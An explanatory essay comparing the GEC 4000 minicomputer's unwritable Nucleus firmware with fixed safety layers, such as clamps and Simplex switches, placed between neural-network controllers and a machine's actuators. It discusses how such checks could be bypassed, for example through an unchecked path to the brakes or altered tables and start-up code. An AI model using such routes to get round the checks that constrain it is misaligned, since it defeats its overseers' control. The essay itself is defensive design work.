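# Fixed Hardware Safety Layers for Neural Controllers, Compared with the GEC 4000's Unwritable Firmware

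## What are unwritable firmware, a learned controller and a safety layer?

The GEC 4000 series was a range of British minicomputers that GEC Computers built from 1973 until about 1995. A kernel of hardware and firmware called Nucleus handled the machine's most basic jobs, such as deciding which program ran next and which memory it could use. No program running on the machine could rewrite Nucleus, which reportedly made the range attractive for security work. Engineers and AI safety researchers now propose a similar arrangement for robots, vehicles and aircraft controlled by neural networks, in which a small piece of fixed hardware logic sits between the network and the motors and the network cannot alter it.

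Nucleus, the GEC 4000's firmware, kept programs out of each other's memory. The newer kind of layer, designed about fifty years later, is meant to keep a machine from hitting someone. Whether the old design has any lessons for the new one depends on exactly what is gained by making a layer impossible to change, and explaining that requires defining some terms.

### The levels of a computer

Engineers usually picture a computer as a stack. The bottom layer is hardware, the physical circuits. The next is firmware, the low-level instructions that a device stores permanently and runs beneath its ordinary programs. The operating system sits above that and shares out memory, processor time and devices among the applications, which do the user's work. The 2017 draft of *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups hardware and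 firmware together as the "platform" and calls everything above them software. A single stack is a simplification, since a modern computer may contain tens or hundreds of small processors with their own firmware, including some in parts as simple as the fans.

Each level relies on the one below and has little independent means of checking it. A personal computer, for example, is started by firmware, traditionally the BIOS. *Guidelines for Protecting Basic Input/Output System (BIOS) Firmware* (Radack, 2011) explains that the BIOS runs before anything else and with very high privileges, so anti-malware products cannot scan it first. Malicious code at that level can then compromise whatever loads later, including the operating system.

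Running code "writes a lower level" when it changes the stored instructions of a level beneath its own. It can change firmware only if some path leads from an instruction the processor executes to the memory chip that holds the firmware. An ordinary PC has such a path because its BIOS sits in rewritable memory, which lets owners install the manufacturer's fixes with a utility program. An attacker can try the same path. The CIH virus, which researchers discovered in 1998, tried to overwrite the BIOS on machines with one widely used chipset. In 2011 it was still the only publicly known malware of its type to have infected a significant number of computers, according to the NIST guidelines quoted in Route Fifty's *Your PC's trusty BIOS could make an attractive cyber target* (2011).

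The word "firmware" is used whether or not such a path exists. NIST's *firmware* glossary entry collects definitions from several NIST publications. One describes programs and data that cannot be written or modified during execution, typically because they are in read-only memory. Another describes instructions in a device's flash memory, which can be rewritten. The GEC 4000's firmware was of the first kind. It also did more than start the machine. *GEC 4000 Series computer systems*, a GEC Computers sales brochure, lists protection, communication between programs and scheduling as jobs that Nucleus handled but most computers left to software.

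### Three senses of "cannot be changed"

People who call safety logic unchangeable may mean that no program can write to it, or that nobody can alter it even with the case open and tools in hand. Neither meaning implies that the logic is correct, though people easily assume it does. A design can have any one of these three properties without the others.

If a circuit board accepts new firmware only after someone moves a small metal jumper by hand, no program can rewrite that firmware, because no program can move the jumper. A technician can move it in a minute. Radack describes such jumpers as one possible safeguard on BIOS updates, and acknowledges that the guidelines do not prevent someone with physical access from modifying the BIOS.

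Read-only memory goes further, since its contents are fixed at the factory. A person who can reach the chip can still often replace it or run a wire around it. Resistance to physical change depends on cost and access, and probably no machine in ordinary use resists it completely. Hardware can, however, fully protect the memory from programs by giving them no way to write to it.

Code that cannot be changed can still be wrong. Suppose a robot arm should never move faster than 1 metre per second, but the engineer who wrote the limiter typed 10. If the limiter is in read-only memory, no program can corrupt or repair it. NIST notes in its guidelines that such memory is strongly protected, but that nobody can update the code in it to fix bugs or patch vulnerabilities. It advises manufacturers to weigh the protection against the inability to update.

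Fixed instructions often rely on data that can be changed. If the arm's limiter reads its speed limit from a settings table, it will enforce whatever number the table holds. NIST treats such settings as "critical data" and warns that an attacker may use a legitimate interface to enter a value that is well-formed but wrong. Nucleus also worked from tables in main memory, so those tables, as well as its unwritable part, determined who could do what.

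### The control loop

A learned controller is a neural network that controls a physical machine. Sensors measure things like the machine's speed, joint angles and distance to the nearest obstacle. The network turns these measurements into commands through a long series of multiplications and additions, using weights set by training rather than by hand. The commands go to actuators, such as motors, brakes, valves or pumps. The sensors then take new readings and the process repeats, often many times a second.

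Let x be the state of the machine and u the command. The network computes u from x, and physics then determines the next state from x and u. A bad command therefore causes a bad movement and also changes the network's next input, and it may put the machine in a situation unlike any in the training data.

Testing alone cannot show that a neural network is safe for every input, because there are too many inputs to try. A machine with ten sensors, each of which can report 1,000 distinct values, has 10^30 possible combinations of readings. Testing a million of them every second would take about 3 × 10^16 years, roughly two million times the age of the universe. A machine with a camera has far more possible inputs.

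The same arithmetic applies to hand-written programs, but an engineer can read a rule such as "if the obstacle is closer than two metres, brake" and know how the program will behave at every distance below two metres. A trained network seldom contains rules that can be read this way, and good behaviour at two neighbouring test points doesn't guarantee good behaviour between them. Mathematical proof is the alternative to testing, and researchers have produced proofs for some neural controllers. But in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2022), Hobbs, Mote and colleagues judged that the complexity of these systems often rules out rigorous guarantees.

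The standard of evidence can also be very high. In their account, commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" if it is expected at most once in a billion flight hours. That is about 114,000 years in the air, which is too long to demonstrate for a new controller through test flights.

### Where the safety layer sits

A safety layer sits between the network and the actuators, an arrangement that Hobbs and colleagues call run time assurance. The network outputs a *desired* command. The layer uses this command and the state of the machine to produce the *actual* command, which is the only one the actuators receive. The layer must first keep the machine within its safety constraints and, subject to that, keep the actual command as close as possible to the desired one. If the network is good, most commands pass through unchanged.

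The layer needs the state as well as the command. The simplest fixed logic is a clamp, which cuts any number above 1 down to 1 and raises any number below −1 up to −1. It is one line long and easy to check, but it treats full throttle the same way on an empty road and in front of a wall. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a rule that two aircraft must never come within 30 metres of each other. Enforcing that rule requires the positions of both aircraft.

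Blocking a command is not always enough to prevent harm. A computer can prevent harm by refusing to let a program read a file, but if a safety layer blocks a steering command, the car keeps moving in the direction it was already going. The layer may therefore have to change the command or substitute its own. In the Simplex architecture, for example, a monitor switches to a simple trusted controller when safety is at risk.

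The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System illustrates how a safety layer works, with a human pilot in place of the neural network. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. At about the third shout, the system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It needed only the aircraft's path, the position of the ground and a manoeuvre that would work, not the reason for the dive.

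This independence from the controller is the main attraction for people who work with neural networks. According to Hobbs and colleagues, verifying the layer gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers don't need to repeat the verification when they change the controller. Hobbs and colleagues do not present the layer as a replacement for some confidence in the controller itself.

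### Anderson's three requirements

Computer security had a standard for this type of mechanism long before anyone wanted to use one with a neural network. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted to let people with different security clearances share one computer, but feared that a malicious user would write a program to take control of it. It commissioned a study from a panel of specialists, and the resulting report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), described the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do.

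Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". The second volume, Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, is more exact about two of these requirements. Tamper-proof covers alteration by a program or by hand, and small enough means, in effect, that someone could prove the mechanism correct.

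So Anderson's requirements cover all three senses of "cannot be changed". Two fall under tamper-proofing, and the third, correctness, falls under smallness. Anderson also requires that programs be unable to bypass the mechanism, which none of the three senses covers. Even an unalterable, flawless mechanism does nothing if the program it should check bypasses it.

Anderson's example is the Honeywell 635 computer, which had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. In principle, this is much like the hardware check people now want for robots. But programs had to call on the operating system, GCOS III, for essential work such as input and output, and the machine suspended the check while most of GCOS III ran. If GCOS III is counted as part of the checking mechanism, then the mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse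 completely. Nor was it tamper-proof, since several teams had already broken in.

Those break-ins also led Anderson to remark that a team of attackers can reveal flaws in a system, but if the team finds none, the system's security remains unknown. The same applies to tests of learned controllers.

The requirements have lasted. The US government's current catalogue of security controls repeats them almost word for word, as CSF Tools' *AC-25* shows, although none of the catalogue's standard baselines makes them compulsory. They carry over to machines with little strain:

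| Requirement | For a reference monitor | For a safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-proof | Nobody can alter the mechanism, by program or by hand | The network cannot alter the layer |
| Always invoked | Every reference by every program, the operating system included, goes through the check | Every command to every actuator passes through the layer |
| Small enough to verify | Analysis and tests can cover the whole mechanism | Engineers can check the layer's logic completely |

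The restated version of tamper-proofing is narrower than Anderson's because it covers only tampering by the network, not by someone with physical access, such as a mechanic. Anderson stated that the reference monitor presupposes physical security and working hardware. He could take guards and locked rooms for granted, but a delivery robot on a pavement has neither. Its safety layer also presupposes working sensors, since a correct rule applied to a false distance reading gives a wrong answer.

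The "always invoked" requirement is stricter than it looks because, as Anderson reasoned, any group of programs exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself be tamper-proof and verifiable. If an oversight lets a vehicle's neural network reach the brakes through a diagnostic cable as well as through the safety layer, the network becomes part of the safety apparatus. Engineers would then have to verify the network, which the safety layer was supposed to make unnecessary.

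Keeping a safety layer small can make it less useful, as the one-line clamp suggests. When the layer protects a physical machine, engineers can check that its logic meets the specification, but they must separately ask whether the specification fits the real machine on, say, a wet floor. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a guarantee derived from a mathematical model is invalid once the machine departs significantly from the model. Anderson's monitor had less of this trouble because it enforced permissions listed in a table rather than relying on predictions about friction.

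The security argument for the GEC 4000 rests mainly on tamper-proofing, and specifically on the claim that no program could rewrite Nucleus. Two robot arms could have limiters that meet this standard perfectly and still be unsafe, one because of the mistyped speed limit and the other because of the forgotten cable. An inspector who checked only whether the network could rewrite the limiter would pass them both. How much of such a machine's safety comes from logic that the network cannot write, and how much from checking every command and being able to verify that the check is correct?

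## How did the GEC 4000's Nucleus work, and what security did it give?

The GEC 4000's firmware, Nucleus, did much of the checking. GEC Computers also took away the special status that an operating system normally has, which probably did at least as much for security.

The motive seems to have been real-time work rather than security. The company's brochure is about this kind of work, in which jobs arrive unpredictably and the urgent ones cannot wait. The Centre for Computing History's *GEC 4080 Computer* shows the control panel from a pair of these machines that, as the museum understands it, ran a strip mill in Sheffield, with one computer ready to take over if the other failed. In a mill like that, a fault in the program that prints reports must not stop the program that controls the rollers.

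### Processes, segments and messages

A GEC 4000 could run up to 256 processes, each a running program together with the memory and devices it was allowed to use. Each process handled one job at a time, then passed the work to another process by sending it a message.

Nucleus divided memory into segments of between 64 bytes and 16 kilobytes. For each segment a process was using, a hardware register held a base (the address where the segment started) and a range (its length). Programs always gave a position within a segment instead of a real memory address, and the hardware added the base to that position while comparing the position with the range.

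Suppose a segment 4,096 bytes long starts at address 200,000. A program that reads position 1,000 gets the byte at address 201,000. Position 5,000 would be address 205,000, which is outside the segment and may belong to another program, so the range check blocks the access. Nucleus also kept separate permissions for each process, so two processes could share a segment that only one of them could change.

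To send a message, a process loaded some registers and executed a special instruction. The message specified a route, carried four parameters and could transfer a segment of data. GEC Computers explains that the system manager decided in advance which routes existed and what format their messages took. Nucleus checked each message against tables in a part of main memory that "normal processes" could not reach directly, though some other processes could.

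Programs also operated devices such as disks and printers by sending them messages. Interrupts, the signals devices send when they need attention, arrived as messages too. GEC advertised this as useful for testing, since engineers could connect the route to a process that imitated the device, and the program under test would run as if the device were there.

The scheduler kept all the processes in a fixed order of priority and ran the first one that had work to do. If an urgent process was waiting for a less urgent one, the scheduler ran the less urgent one so that the urgent one could continue. This was simple enough to build into hardware, but it offered no defence against a high-priority process stuck in a loop. Nucleus would keep running that process while every lower-priority process waited.

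### A disk request, granted and refused

Suppose a program in the mill needs 512 bytes of settings for the next strip of steel, and the settings are on disk. Under OS4000, GEC's multi-user operating system, the request would have gone roughly like this:

1. The mill program puts the number of its route to the filing system in a register, adds parameters that identify the data, attaches the 4,096-byte segment as a place to put it, and executes the message instruction. The same instruction can suspend the program until a reply comes.
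2. Nucleus looks up the route. The mill program has it and the format is right, so Nucleus delivers the message.
3. The scheduler runs the filing system, which is an ordinary process, once nothing more urgent is ready.
4. The filing system works out where on the disk the settings are and sends a message to the disk driver, also an ordinary process. Nucleus checks this route as well.
5. The driver sends the disk controller a command made up of a route, a starting address in memory, a count of 512 bytes and the instruction to read. Nucleus checks that the driver may use that stretch of memory and that the disk controller is allocated to the driver.
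6. An input/output processor carries out the transfer without further help from the main processor. It lets the controller write only to the successive memory locations that belong to this transfer.
7. The controller signals that it has finished, and Nucleus passes the signal to the driver as a message. Replies go back along the chain and the mill program resumes.

Suppose a fault makes the mill program send its own read command straight to the disk controller. The program has no route to the controller, so Nucleus rejects the message and the disk does nothing. Nucleus can also reject a command from the driver, even though the disk belongs to it. If the driver requests 4,000 bytes starting at position 1,000 of the segment, the transfer would run to position 5,000, past the end of the segment, so Nucleus rejects it.

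After a refusal, Nucleus sent a message with the details to a routine in the operating system. The message had no special priority. GEC's brochure presented this as an advantage, because a background program's mistake should not interrupt an urgent process. Blocking was immediate, but any further response, such as stopping the faulty program, could therefore be late. If a process crashed, Nucleus informed the process that owned it. The owner could restart the crashed process, carry on without it or bring down the whole system.

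The filing system, rather than Nucleus, decided whether the mill program could read that particular file. Nucleus handled segments, routes and devices, but not files. If the filing system had handed over the wrong file, every message involved would still have followed Nucleus's rules. The privacy of users' files therefore depended on ordinary, rewritable software.

### An operating system without privileges

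Most processors have a privileged mode, in which a program may use every instruction, including those that change or suspend memory protection. The core of the operating system runs in this mode. Landwehr, Tretick and colleagues (1987) reviewed six computer architectures for the US Navy in *A Framework for Evaluating Computer Architectures to Support Systems with Security Requirements*. They criticised the design of two of the Navy's own shipboard machines for encouraging programmers to run large parts of the system in privileged mode, where the software could violate the policies it was meant to enforce.

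The GEC 4000 had no such mode. Its filing system, device drivers and memory manager all ran as processes, each confined to its own segments and routes. A disk driver could operate only its disk controller. This separation let staff restart just the filing system, and let a process restart a crashed driver, according to *OS4000* (2022), a nuclear physicist's recollections of using the machines in the 1980s.

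In this recollection, the GEC 4000 was fast, even though each request needed several messages and each message needed a check. Colleagues who heard its process-switching time thought it slow until they realised the figure was in microseconds, not milliseconds. One GEC 4090 that served as the front end to a mainframe had to run at reduced speed so that the mainframe could keep up.

### The security argument

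The usual short version of the argument is that no program could rewrite Nucleus, so no program could defeat it. That leaves out several steps. A fuller version would be:

1. In normal operation, every program on the machine runs as a process.
2. Nucleus checks every memory access, message and device command that a process makes.
3. No process can write to the firmware that makes the checks.
4. No process can put the machine into a mode where the checks are off.
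5. Therefore no process, however hostile or faulty, can switch the checks off.

Unwritable firmware supplies only the third step. The Honeywell 635 also had its memory check in hardware, but it suspended the check in privileged mode, so an attacker who took over the operating system didn't need to alter it. The GEC 4000 prevented this attack by having no privileged mode. If it had kept one, its unwritable firmware would have added much less security.

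The conclusion does rule out some serious attacks. On a conventional machine, an intruder who finds a flaw in the core of the operating system can overwrite the code that controls who may read what, and then grant or refuse access at will. The intruder can also hide, since any tool that looks for the intrusion has to rely on the altered code. On a GEC 4000, the intruder could not overwrite that code. A driver with a bad memory address could not damage the scheduler by accident either.

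Firmware protected Nucleus from errors in its own tables. If Nucleus had been stored in main memory, in segments that no process may touch, the machine would have been just as safe as long as the tables were right, but a single wrong entry could have let a process rewrite Nucleus itself. With Nucleus in firmware, a wrong entry could still expose any data on the machine, but no process could rewrite Nucleus. Reloading correct tables would therefore make the machine sound again, provided that Nucleus had been sound in the first place.

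So the argument shows that the checks stayed on. Whether they enforced the right permissions depended on the tables.

### Who could write the system tables

The GEC 4000's system tables had to change while the machine was in use. When a user logged in, for example, the machine needed new processes, memory for them and routes between them. Nucleus left these decisions to certain processes that could change the relevant tables, which made them privileged even though the machine had no privileged mode. Other processes sent requests to these privileged processes, which were supposed to vet them before making the changes.

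Suppose the process that loads programs has a bug. A user asks it to load a program and names segment 310, which holds somebody else's payroll, as the program's workspace. The loader should check that the segment belongs to this user, but it doesn't, and it writes the entry in the table. When the program reads the payroll, Nucleus checks each access only against the table, so it approves the access and reports no violation. If segment 310 held the system tables themselves, the user's program could give itself access to everything else on the machine.

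The routes had a similar weakness. A program could not tell whether a route led to a real device or to a process imitating one, which made testing convenient. It also meant that anyone who could edit the route table could place a process between a program and its printer and copy everything the program sent. GEC's brochure doesn't discuss this possibility, but it follows from how the routes worked.

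Landwehr and colleagues required the mechanism that translates a program's addresses to lie outside the memory that user programs can address, so that users could not change the translation. The GEC 4000 met this requirement for normal processes but could not meet it for trusted ones, because their job was to change the translation tables. Anderson's rule treats any program exempt from the check as part of the security apparatus, so anyone assessing the machine would have had to verify every trusted process as well as Nucleus.

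How many there were, and how often they changed the tables, probably varied widely between installations. *OS4000* includes a recollection of a "very basic" scheme in which permissions were fixed at system generation, when staff built the version of the operating system for their site. GEC also describes the system manager setting up routes in advance. According to other descriptions of OS4000, the tables changed whenever a user logged in or out. These accounts may all be right. A computer running the same twenty programs in a steel mill for ten years would hardly need to change its tables, while University College London had more than 100 people using its GEC machines at once. The mill's computer would be easier to secure, even with exactly the same firmware.

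Two features left smaller security gaps. The first was the semaphore, a marker that processes use to take turns with something they share. Nucleus carried out the operations on semaphores, but the semaphores were ordinary data in memory that the processes shared. A faulty process could presumably overwrite a semaphore, or claim it and never release it. GEC's brochure says that messages were safer and offers semaphores for simple cases where messages took too much time.

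The second came in the 1980s, when GEC introduced an input/output processor for more intelligent controllers. Older input/output processors had confined each transfer to its own locations, but the new controllers could use main memory more freely. If one of them could reach the system tables, its firmware also needed to be trustworthy, and a guarantee about what *processes* could do would not have covered it.

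### Starting up without Nucleus

Nucleus could not work until its system tables existed, so the processor had a second mode, called Basic Test, for creating them. In this mode Nucleus was off, and a single program ran in the lowest 64 kilobytes of memory. The program set up the tables and then executed an instruction that switched the processor to normal operation, known as Full Nucleus. No instruction could return the processor to Basic Test. An operator had to do that from the front panel, which stopped any operating system that was running.

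Landwehr and colleagues treat this moment as a separate security requirement. They ask for a reliable way to get a machine into a consistent first state, warn that programs running in that state with access to everything need great care, and say that arbitrary programs should not be able to start the procedure. The one-way switch met the last requirement well because a hostile process could not return the machine to Basic Test, which is why the fourth step of the security argument holds.

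The start-up program ran with no checks on it and wrote the tables that Nucleus then enforced. If an attacker altered the stored copy of that program, Nucleus would start normally at the next restart and enforce the attacker's permissions, so the attacker did not need to break Nucleus itself. Protecting the program therefore depended on the filing system and on whoever had the key to the computer room, because they controlled who could write to the disk or tape that held it.

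Anyone in the room could use the front panel. This was reasonable for a machine in a 6-foot rack behind a locked door, and Anderson had assumed similar physical protection for his reference monitor.

### Errors in the firmware, and where it was kept

Like any unchangeable code, Nucleus could contain mistakes. A mistake in how it compared a position with a segment's range would have affected every process on every machine with that version of the firmware. No list of faults in Nucleus seems to have survived, which is weak evidence either way. GEC's customers ran the machines for decades, and London Underground still had some in use in 2021. Long service shows that a machine runs its normal programs reliably, but it is much weaker evidence that the machine would withstand someone looking for a flaw.

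Each function that GEC moved into firmware was safe from tampering, but it also gave an examiner more to verify. A memory check alone takes a few lines of logic. Nucleus handled memory protection, messages, scheduling, semaphores, devices and error reports, and on the cheaper models the firmware also ran the first input/output channel. Neither GEC's brochure nor Our Computer Heritage's *GEC Computers Ltd* (2015), a history of the company, mentions a proof or formal specification of Nucleus.

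A more basic uncertainty is what kind of memory held the firmware. GEC's brochure calls Nucleus "hardware". The Centre for Computing History's page on the 4080 refers to "fast-access firmware", while the Centre's *GEC Computers* refers to "hardware and microcode", microcode being the small steps that make up each processor instruction. *OS4000* puts a question mark after "micro-programmed". None of these sources says whether the microcode was in read-only chips or in memory that the machine filled at start-up.

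The processors' construction doesn't show whether Nucleus could be rewritten. The original 4080 spread its processor over about 15 circuit boards. GEC built the later 4060 and 4090 from AMD's Am2900 chips, which take their instructions from a separate microcode memory that a designer could make read-only or writable. The 4220 used gate arrays, chips whose manufacturer wires up standard components to suit the customer. The Centre for Computing History's *GEC 4000 Computer* lists a GEC hardware handbook on Nucleus, which is the most likely place to find the answer.

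What "unwritable" means here depends on how the machine stored its microcode. If the microcode was in read-only chips, an attacker would have had to physically replace them. If the machine loaded it at start-up, running programs might still have had no way to alter it, but anyone who altered the stored copy would have changed Nucleus at the next restart. The statement that no code running on the system could reprogram the firmware fits both cases.

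### Nucleus as software

On two later machines, Nucleus was certainly not in hardware. By 1978 GEC's management wanted a more powerful computer that could run both Unix and the software its existing customers had paid for. The result was the Series 63, which GEC announced in May 1983. According to Our Computer Heritage, GEC sold about 22 of them. The Series 63 had no Nucleus of its own, so its version of OS4000 needed a program that imitated one. The last model in the 4000 line, the 4310, was a standard Motorola processor board that ran an emulation of the 4220.

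| Machine | Processor | Form of Nucleus |
|---|---|---|
| 4080 | About 15 boards of purpose-built logic | Hardware and firmware |
| 4060 and 4090 | AMD Am2900 chips | Hardware and firmware |
| 4220 | Gate arrays | Hardware and firmware |
| Series 63 | A new design without Nucleus | Software |
| 4310 | Motorola 88100 | Software |

Programs written for the older machines worked much the same with the software version of Nucleus, which carried the same messages and refused the same requests. According to the recollections in *OS4000*, this version was fast enough on 1980s hardware. Speed was therefore no longer much of a reason to put Nucleus in hardware, and customers mainly stood to lose protection from tampering.

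How much they lost depends on details missing from these accounts. An emulator is a program held in the host machine's memory, and its Nucleus is part of that program. The emulated programs could not write to the Nucleus unless the emulator allowed it, by design or through a bug. Other software running on the host, at the emulator's level or below, might have been able to. If the 4310's emulator was alone on its board and started from read-only memory, the practical loss may have been slight. If it ran on a general-purpose operating system, it could have been no more secure than that system.

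In either case, the third step of the 4310's security argument was a claim that a piece of software had no exploitable faults. The original 4080 design had not needed that claim, because the argument there was that no path in the circuits led from a program to the firmware. The UK IT Security Evaluation and Certification Scheme's *Certified Product List* (2000) later gave a general warning that results apply to a specific version of a product, and that moving it to a different hardware platform may expose vulnerabilities absent from the original.

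### Did security customers buy it?

The evidence that Nucleus attracted security customers is thin. The claim comes from one unsourced sentence in an online encyclopedia. In its brochure, GEC promised "secure protection" between processes, but it mentioned no security customers and recommended the design for real-time work. Our Computer Heritage's long list of users includes universities, steelmakers, railways, fire brigades, the Met Office and the Prestel information service. A military version of the 4080 processed radar data for the Nimrod AEW.3, a British early-warning aircraft that never entered service. This was a defence use, but radar processing needs speed and reliability, so it isn't evidence that anyone chose the machine to keep secrets.

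Intelligence agencies do not usually appear on customer lists, but *OS4000* mentions use at "The Foreign Office" in Cheltenham, apparently a euphemism for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its author guesses that a security certificate was the reason, but refers readers to the same encyclopedia as the only accessible account of the machines, so the recollection can't count as independent support for the certificate.

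The certificate would have belonged to SCP-2, a secure operating system for the GEC 4000. SCP-2 offered multilevel security, which lets people with different clearances share one machine. Such sharing had prompted Anderson's study. The encyclopedia lists SCP-2 with the label "A1/B3". A1 and B3 were the highest and second-highest classes in the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, the 1983 US Department of Defense standard known as the Orange Book. An evaluated system received only one class, so "A1/B3" looks more like a design target than an award.

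No public record of an evaluation of SCP-2 seems to exist. The British list of April 2000 includes UK certificates going back to 1992, but none for SCP-2 or any other GEC product. This is weak evidence that SCP-2 was never evaluated, because GEC's successor had stopped making the machines about five years earlier, an old certificate could have lapsed, and a secret evaluation would not appear in public records. SCP-2 may well have been very secure, but this evidence does not support calling it certified.

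### SCOMP, which did have a certificate

Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP), which ran an operating system called STOP, dates from the same period, had similar aims, and is much better documented. In 1982 Honeywell asked the Department of Defense's new Computer Security Center to evaluate the system, and Padilla and Benzel (1985), in *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). STOP Release 2.1*, report that it received an A1 rating. *Analysis of a Kernel Verification*, a paper on the mathematical part of the work, calls SCOMP the first commercially available operating system with formal verification, and the first to be evaluated against the A1 requirements.

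*Secure Communications Processor STOP Release 2.1* describes the system as a combination of hardware and software, and the rating named a particular release of the software, so the Center was not rating a piece of unwritable hardware. Honeywell's engineers wrote a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the security mechanisms must do. Landwehr and colleagues note that parts of it corresponded to functions in the hardware. According to Padilla and Benzel, class A1 differed from other classes in the assurance that came from this specification and from formally verifying the mechanisms.

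SCOMP also had to enforce labels such as "secret" whatever a file's owner wanted, keep extensive audit records and give users a connection to the system that no program could forge. Nucleus, as GEC describes it, did none of these things. It managed numbered processes and segments, with no record of which documents were secret or who was using the machine. Landwehr and colleagues required a link between each user and the part of the system acting for that user, so that actions could be traced to individuals. On a GEC 4000, the operating system had to provide that link. SCP-2 must have added labels and users in software, and an A1 evaluation would have had to examine that software however well Nucleus protected itself.

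The evaluators tested SCOMP extensively for its A1 rating, and Honeywell corrected every flaw they found, but Padilla and Benzel state that this did not guarantee that none remained. Landwehr and colleagues were similarly cautious about proofs, because specifications can contain mistakes, hardware can malfunction, and attackers can use a path that the proof does not cover. In their experience, confidence in a system usually came from several independent controls, all of which would have to fail before anyone could breach it. Nucleus could have been a strong control of this kind, but it could not replace the others, because the tables, the start-up program and the filing system all lay outside the firmware.

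## How can fixed logic keep a neural controller safe?

Nucleus could check a request against a table, because a process's right to use a segment does not depend on how fast anything is moving. Logic that protects a moving machine has to predict what a command will do, so engineers build some knowledge of the machine into it. They mainly use three mechanisms: the clamp, the Simplex switch and the safety filter, which replaces a dangerous command with the closest safe one. The clamp requires the least knowledge and prevents the fewest accidents, while the filter usually requires the most knowledge.

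### Clamps

For a command u with limits of −1 and 1, Hobbs and colleagues write the clamp as max(−1, min(1, u)). It needs no sensors, always produces an answer, and keeps the output within the limits whatever network produces u. Some safety filters rely on derivatives, which the clamp lacks at its corners, so they need a smooth version such as tanh(u). The smooth version also slightly changes commands already within the limits, for instance turning 0.5 into 0.46.

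A clamp limits each command separately, but harm often comes from a quantity that builds up over many commands. Suppose a clamp limits the motor in a robot's joint to 10 newton metres, which is enough to speed the joint up by 5 radians per second every second. If the network commands the maximum for two seconds, starting from rest, the arm will be turning at 10 radians per second, or about one and a half turns per second, without the motor exceeding its limit. Similarly, a drug pump that caps each dose at 2 millilitres can still deliver 120 millilitres in an hour if the network commands a dose every minute. Preventing this requires logic that adds up past doses.

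Clamps work well when the dangerous quantity closely follows the command. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, which reports flight tests in September 2024 of a modified F-16 controlled by a human pilot instead of a neural network. They wanted to keep the load factor, the multiple of normal gravity that the pilot feels, between 0.2 and 4. In their model, the load factor N follows the commanded value u according to dN/dt = (u − N)/τ, where the constant τ sets how quickly the aircraft responds. N therefore moves towards u and never past it. If N starts between 0.2 and 4 and the clamp keeps u in that range, N stays there too.

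When the pilot of the real aircraft pulled hard on the stick, the clamped command stayed within the limits, but the measured load factor exceeded them by fractions of a g because the actuators were more complicated than the model assumed. Singletary and colleagues suggest setting the clamp slightly inside the true limit or using a better model.

To design a clamp, engineers need to know which commands are acceptable in all the states the machine can reach. For many hazards, hardly any commands meet that requirement. For example, a speed clamp strict enough for a vehicle touching a wall would stop it from driving anywhere.

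### States from which the machine can recover

A more useful rule has to take the machine's state into account and do more than check that nothing has gone wrong yet. A vehicle travelling at 2 m/s straight towards a wall half a metre away has not hit anything. But if its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s every second, it needs at least v²/(2b) = 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop, where v is its speed and b is its braking deceleration. It will hit the wall whatever the controller does.

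Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule, from a smaller safe set, which contains only the states from which the machine can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) defines the recoverable set as the states from which a particular safe controller could take over and never break a rule.

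If the vehicle's safe controller brakes as hard as it can, the recoverable set contains every state in which the clear distance d is at least v²/4. A safe controller that brakes at only 1 m/s² would need v²/2, so its recoverable set would be smaller. The set depends on the machine and the safe controller, not on the network.

### The Simplex switch

In the version of Simplex that gives the clearest guarantee, a monitor predicts what would happen if the network's command ran for one control period and the safe controller then took over. If the machine would stay safe throughout, the command goes to the actuators. Otherwise, the safe controller takes over immediately.

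Take the same vehicle, moving at 2 m/s with brakes that can slow it by 2 m/s². The layer runs every 0.1 seconds, and the network has just commanded an acceleration of 1 m/s². The monitor calculates:

1. During the next 0.1 s the vehicle would travel 2 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.205 m, and its speed would rise to 2.1 m/s.
2. From that speed it would need 2.1²/(2 × 2) = 1.1025 m to stop.
3. The command is therefore safe only if at least 0.205 + 1.1025 = 1.3075 m of floor is clear.

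The monitor passes the command if there is 1.5 m of clear floor. With 1.3 m, the clear distance is 7.5 mm too short, so the monitor blocks the command and the safe controller brakes instead. The vehicle stops after 1 m, with 0.3 m to spare.

The prediction is needed to prevent a collision. A monitor that checked only the current state would have let the network accelerate, because the vehicle had 1.3 m of clear floor and needed only 1 m to stop. By the next check, the vehicle would have been 1.095 m from the wall and would have needed 1.1025 m to stop, so it would have hit the wall at about 0.17 m/s even with full braking. The impact would be minor, but the shortfall would be larger with a faster vehicle or a slower network that needed a longer control period.

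An engineer can check the monitor's calculation by hand. It used the distance, speed, brake strength, length of the control period and one number from the network.

### Why the guarantee does not depend on the network

Let R be the recoverable set, x the current state and u the network's command. F(x, u) is the state one control period later, and s(x) is the command the safe controller would give in state x. The layer sends u if F(x, u) is in R, and otherwise sends s(x).

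Suppose the machine is in R now. There are two cases:

- The layer sends u. It does this only if F(x, u) is in R, so the next state is in R.
- The layer sends s(x). Any state that the safe controller reaches from R is itself recoverable, because the safe controller can simply carry on. So the next state is again in R.

The same reasoning applies to every later state, so a machine that starts in R never leaves it. Hobbs and colleagues give essentially this argument, which doesn't depend on the network's size, training or weights. It holds even if the command u comes from a coin toss, or from an attacker who has taken over the network and is trying to crash the vehicle.

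The proof does rely on four conditions:

1. **The check is sound.** It passes a command only if the next state really is in R. It may refuse some harmless commands, which makes the machine less useful but not less safe.
2. **The machine starts in R.** Turning the layer on half a metre from the wall at 2 m/s would achieve nothing.
3. **A safe action always exists.** In every state in R, the safe controller must have a command that the real actuators can carry out.
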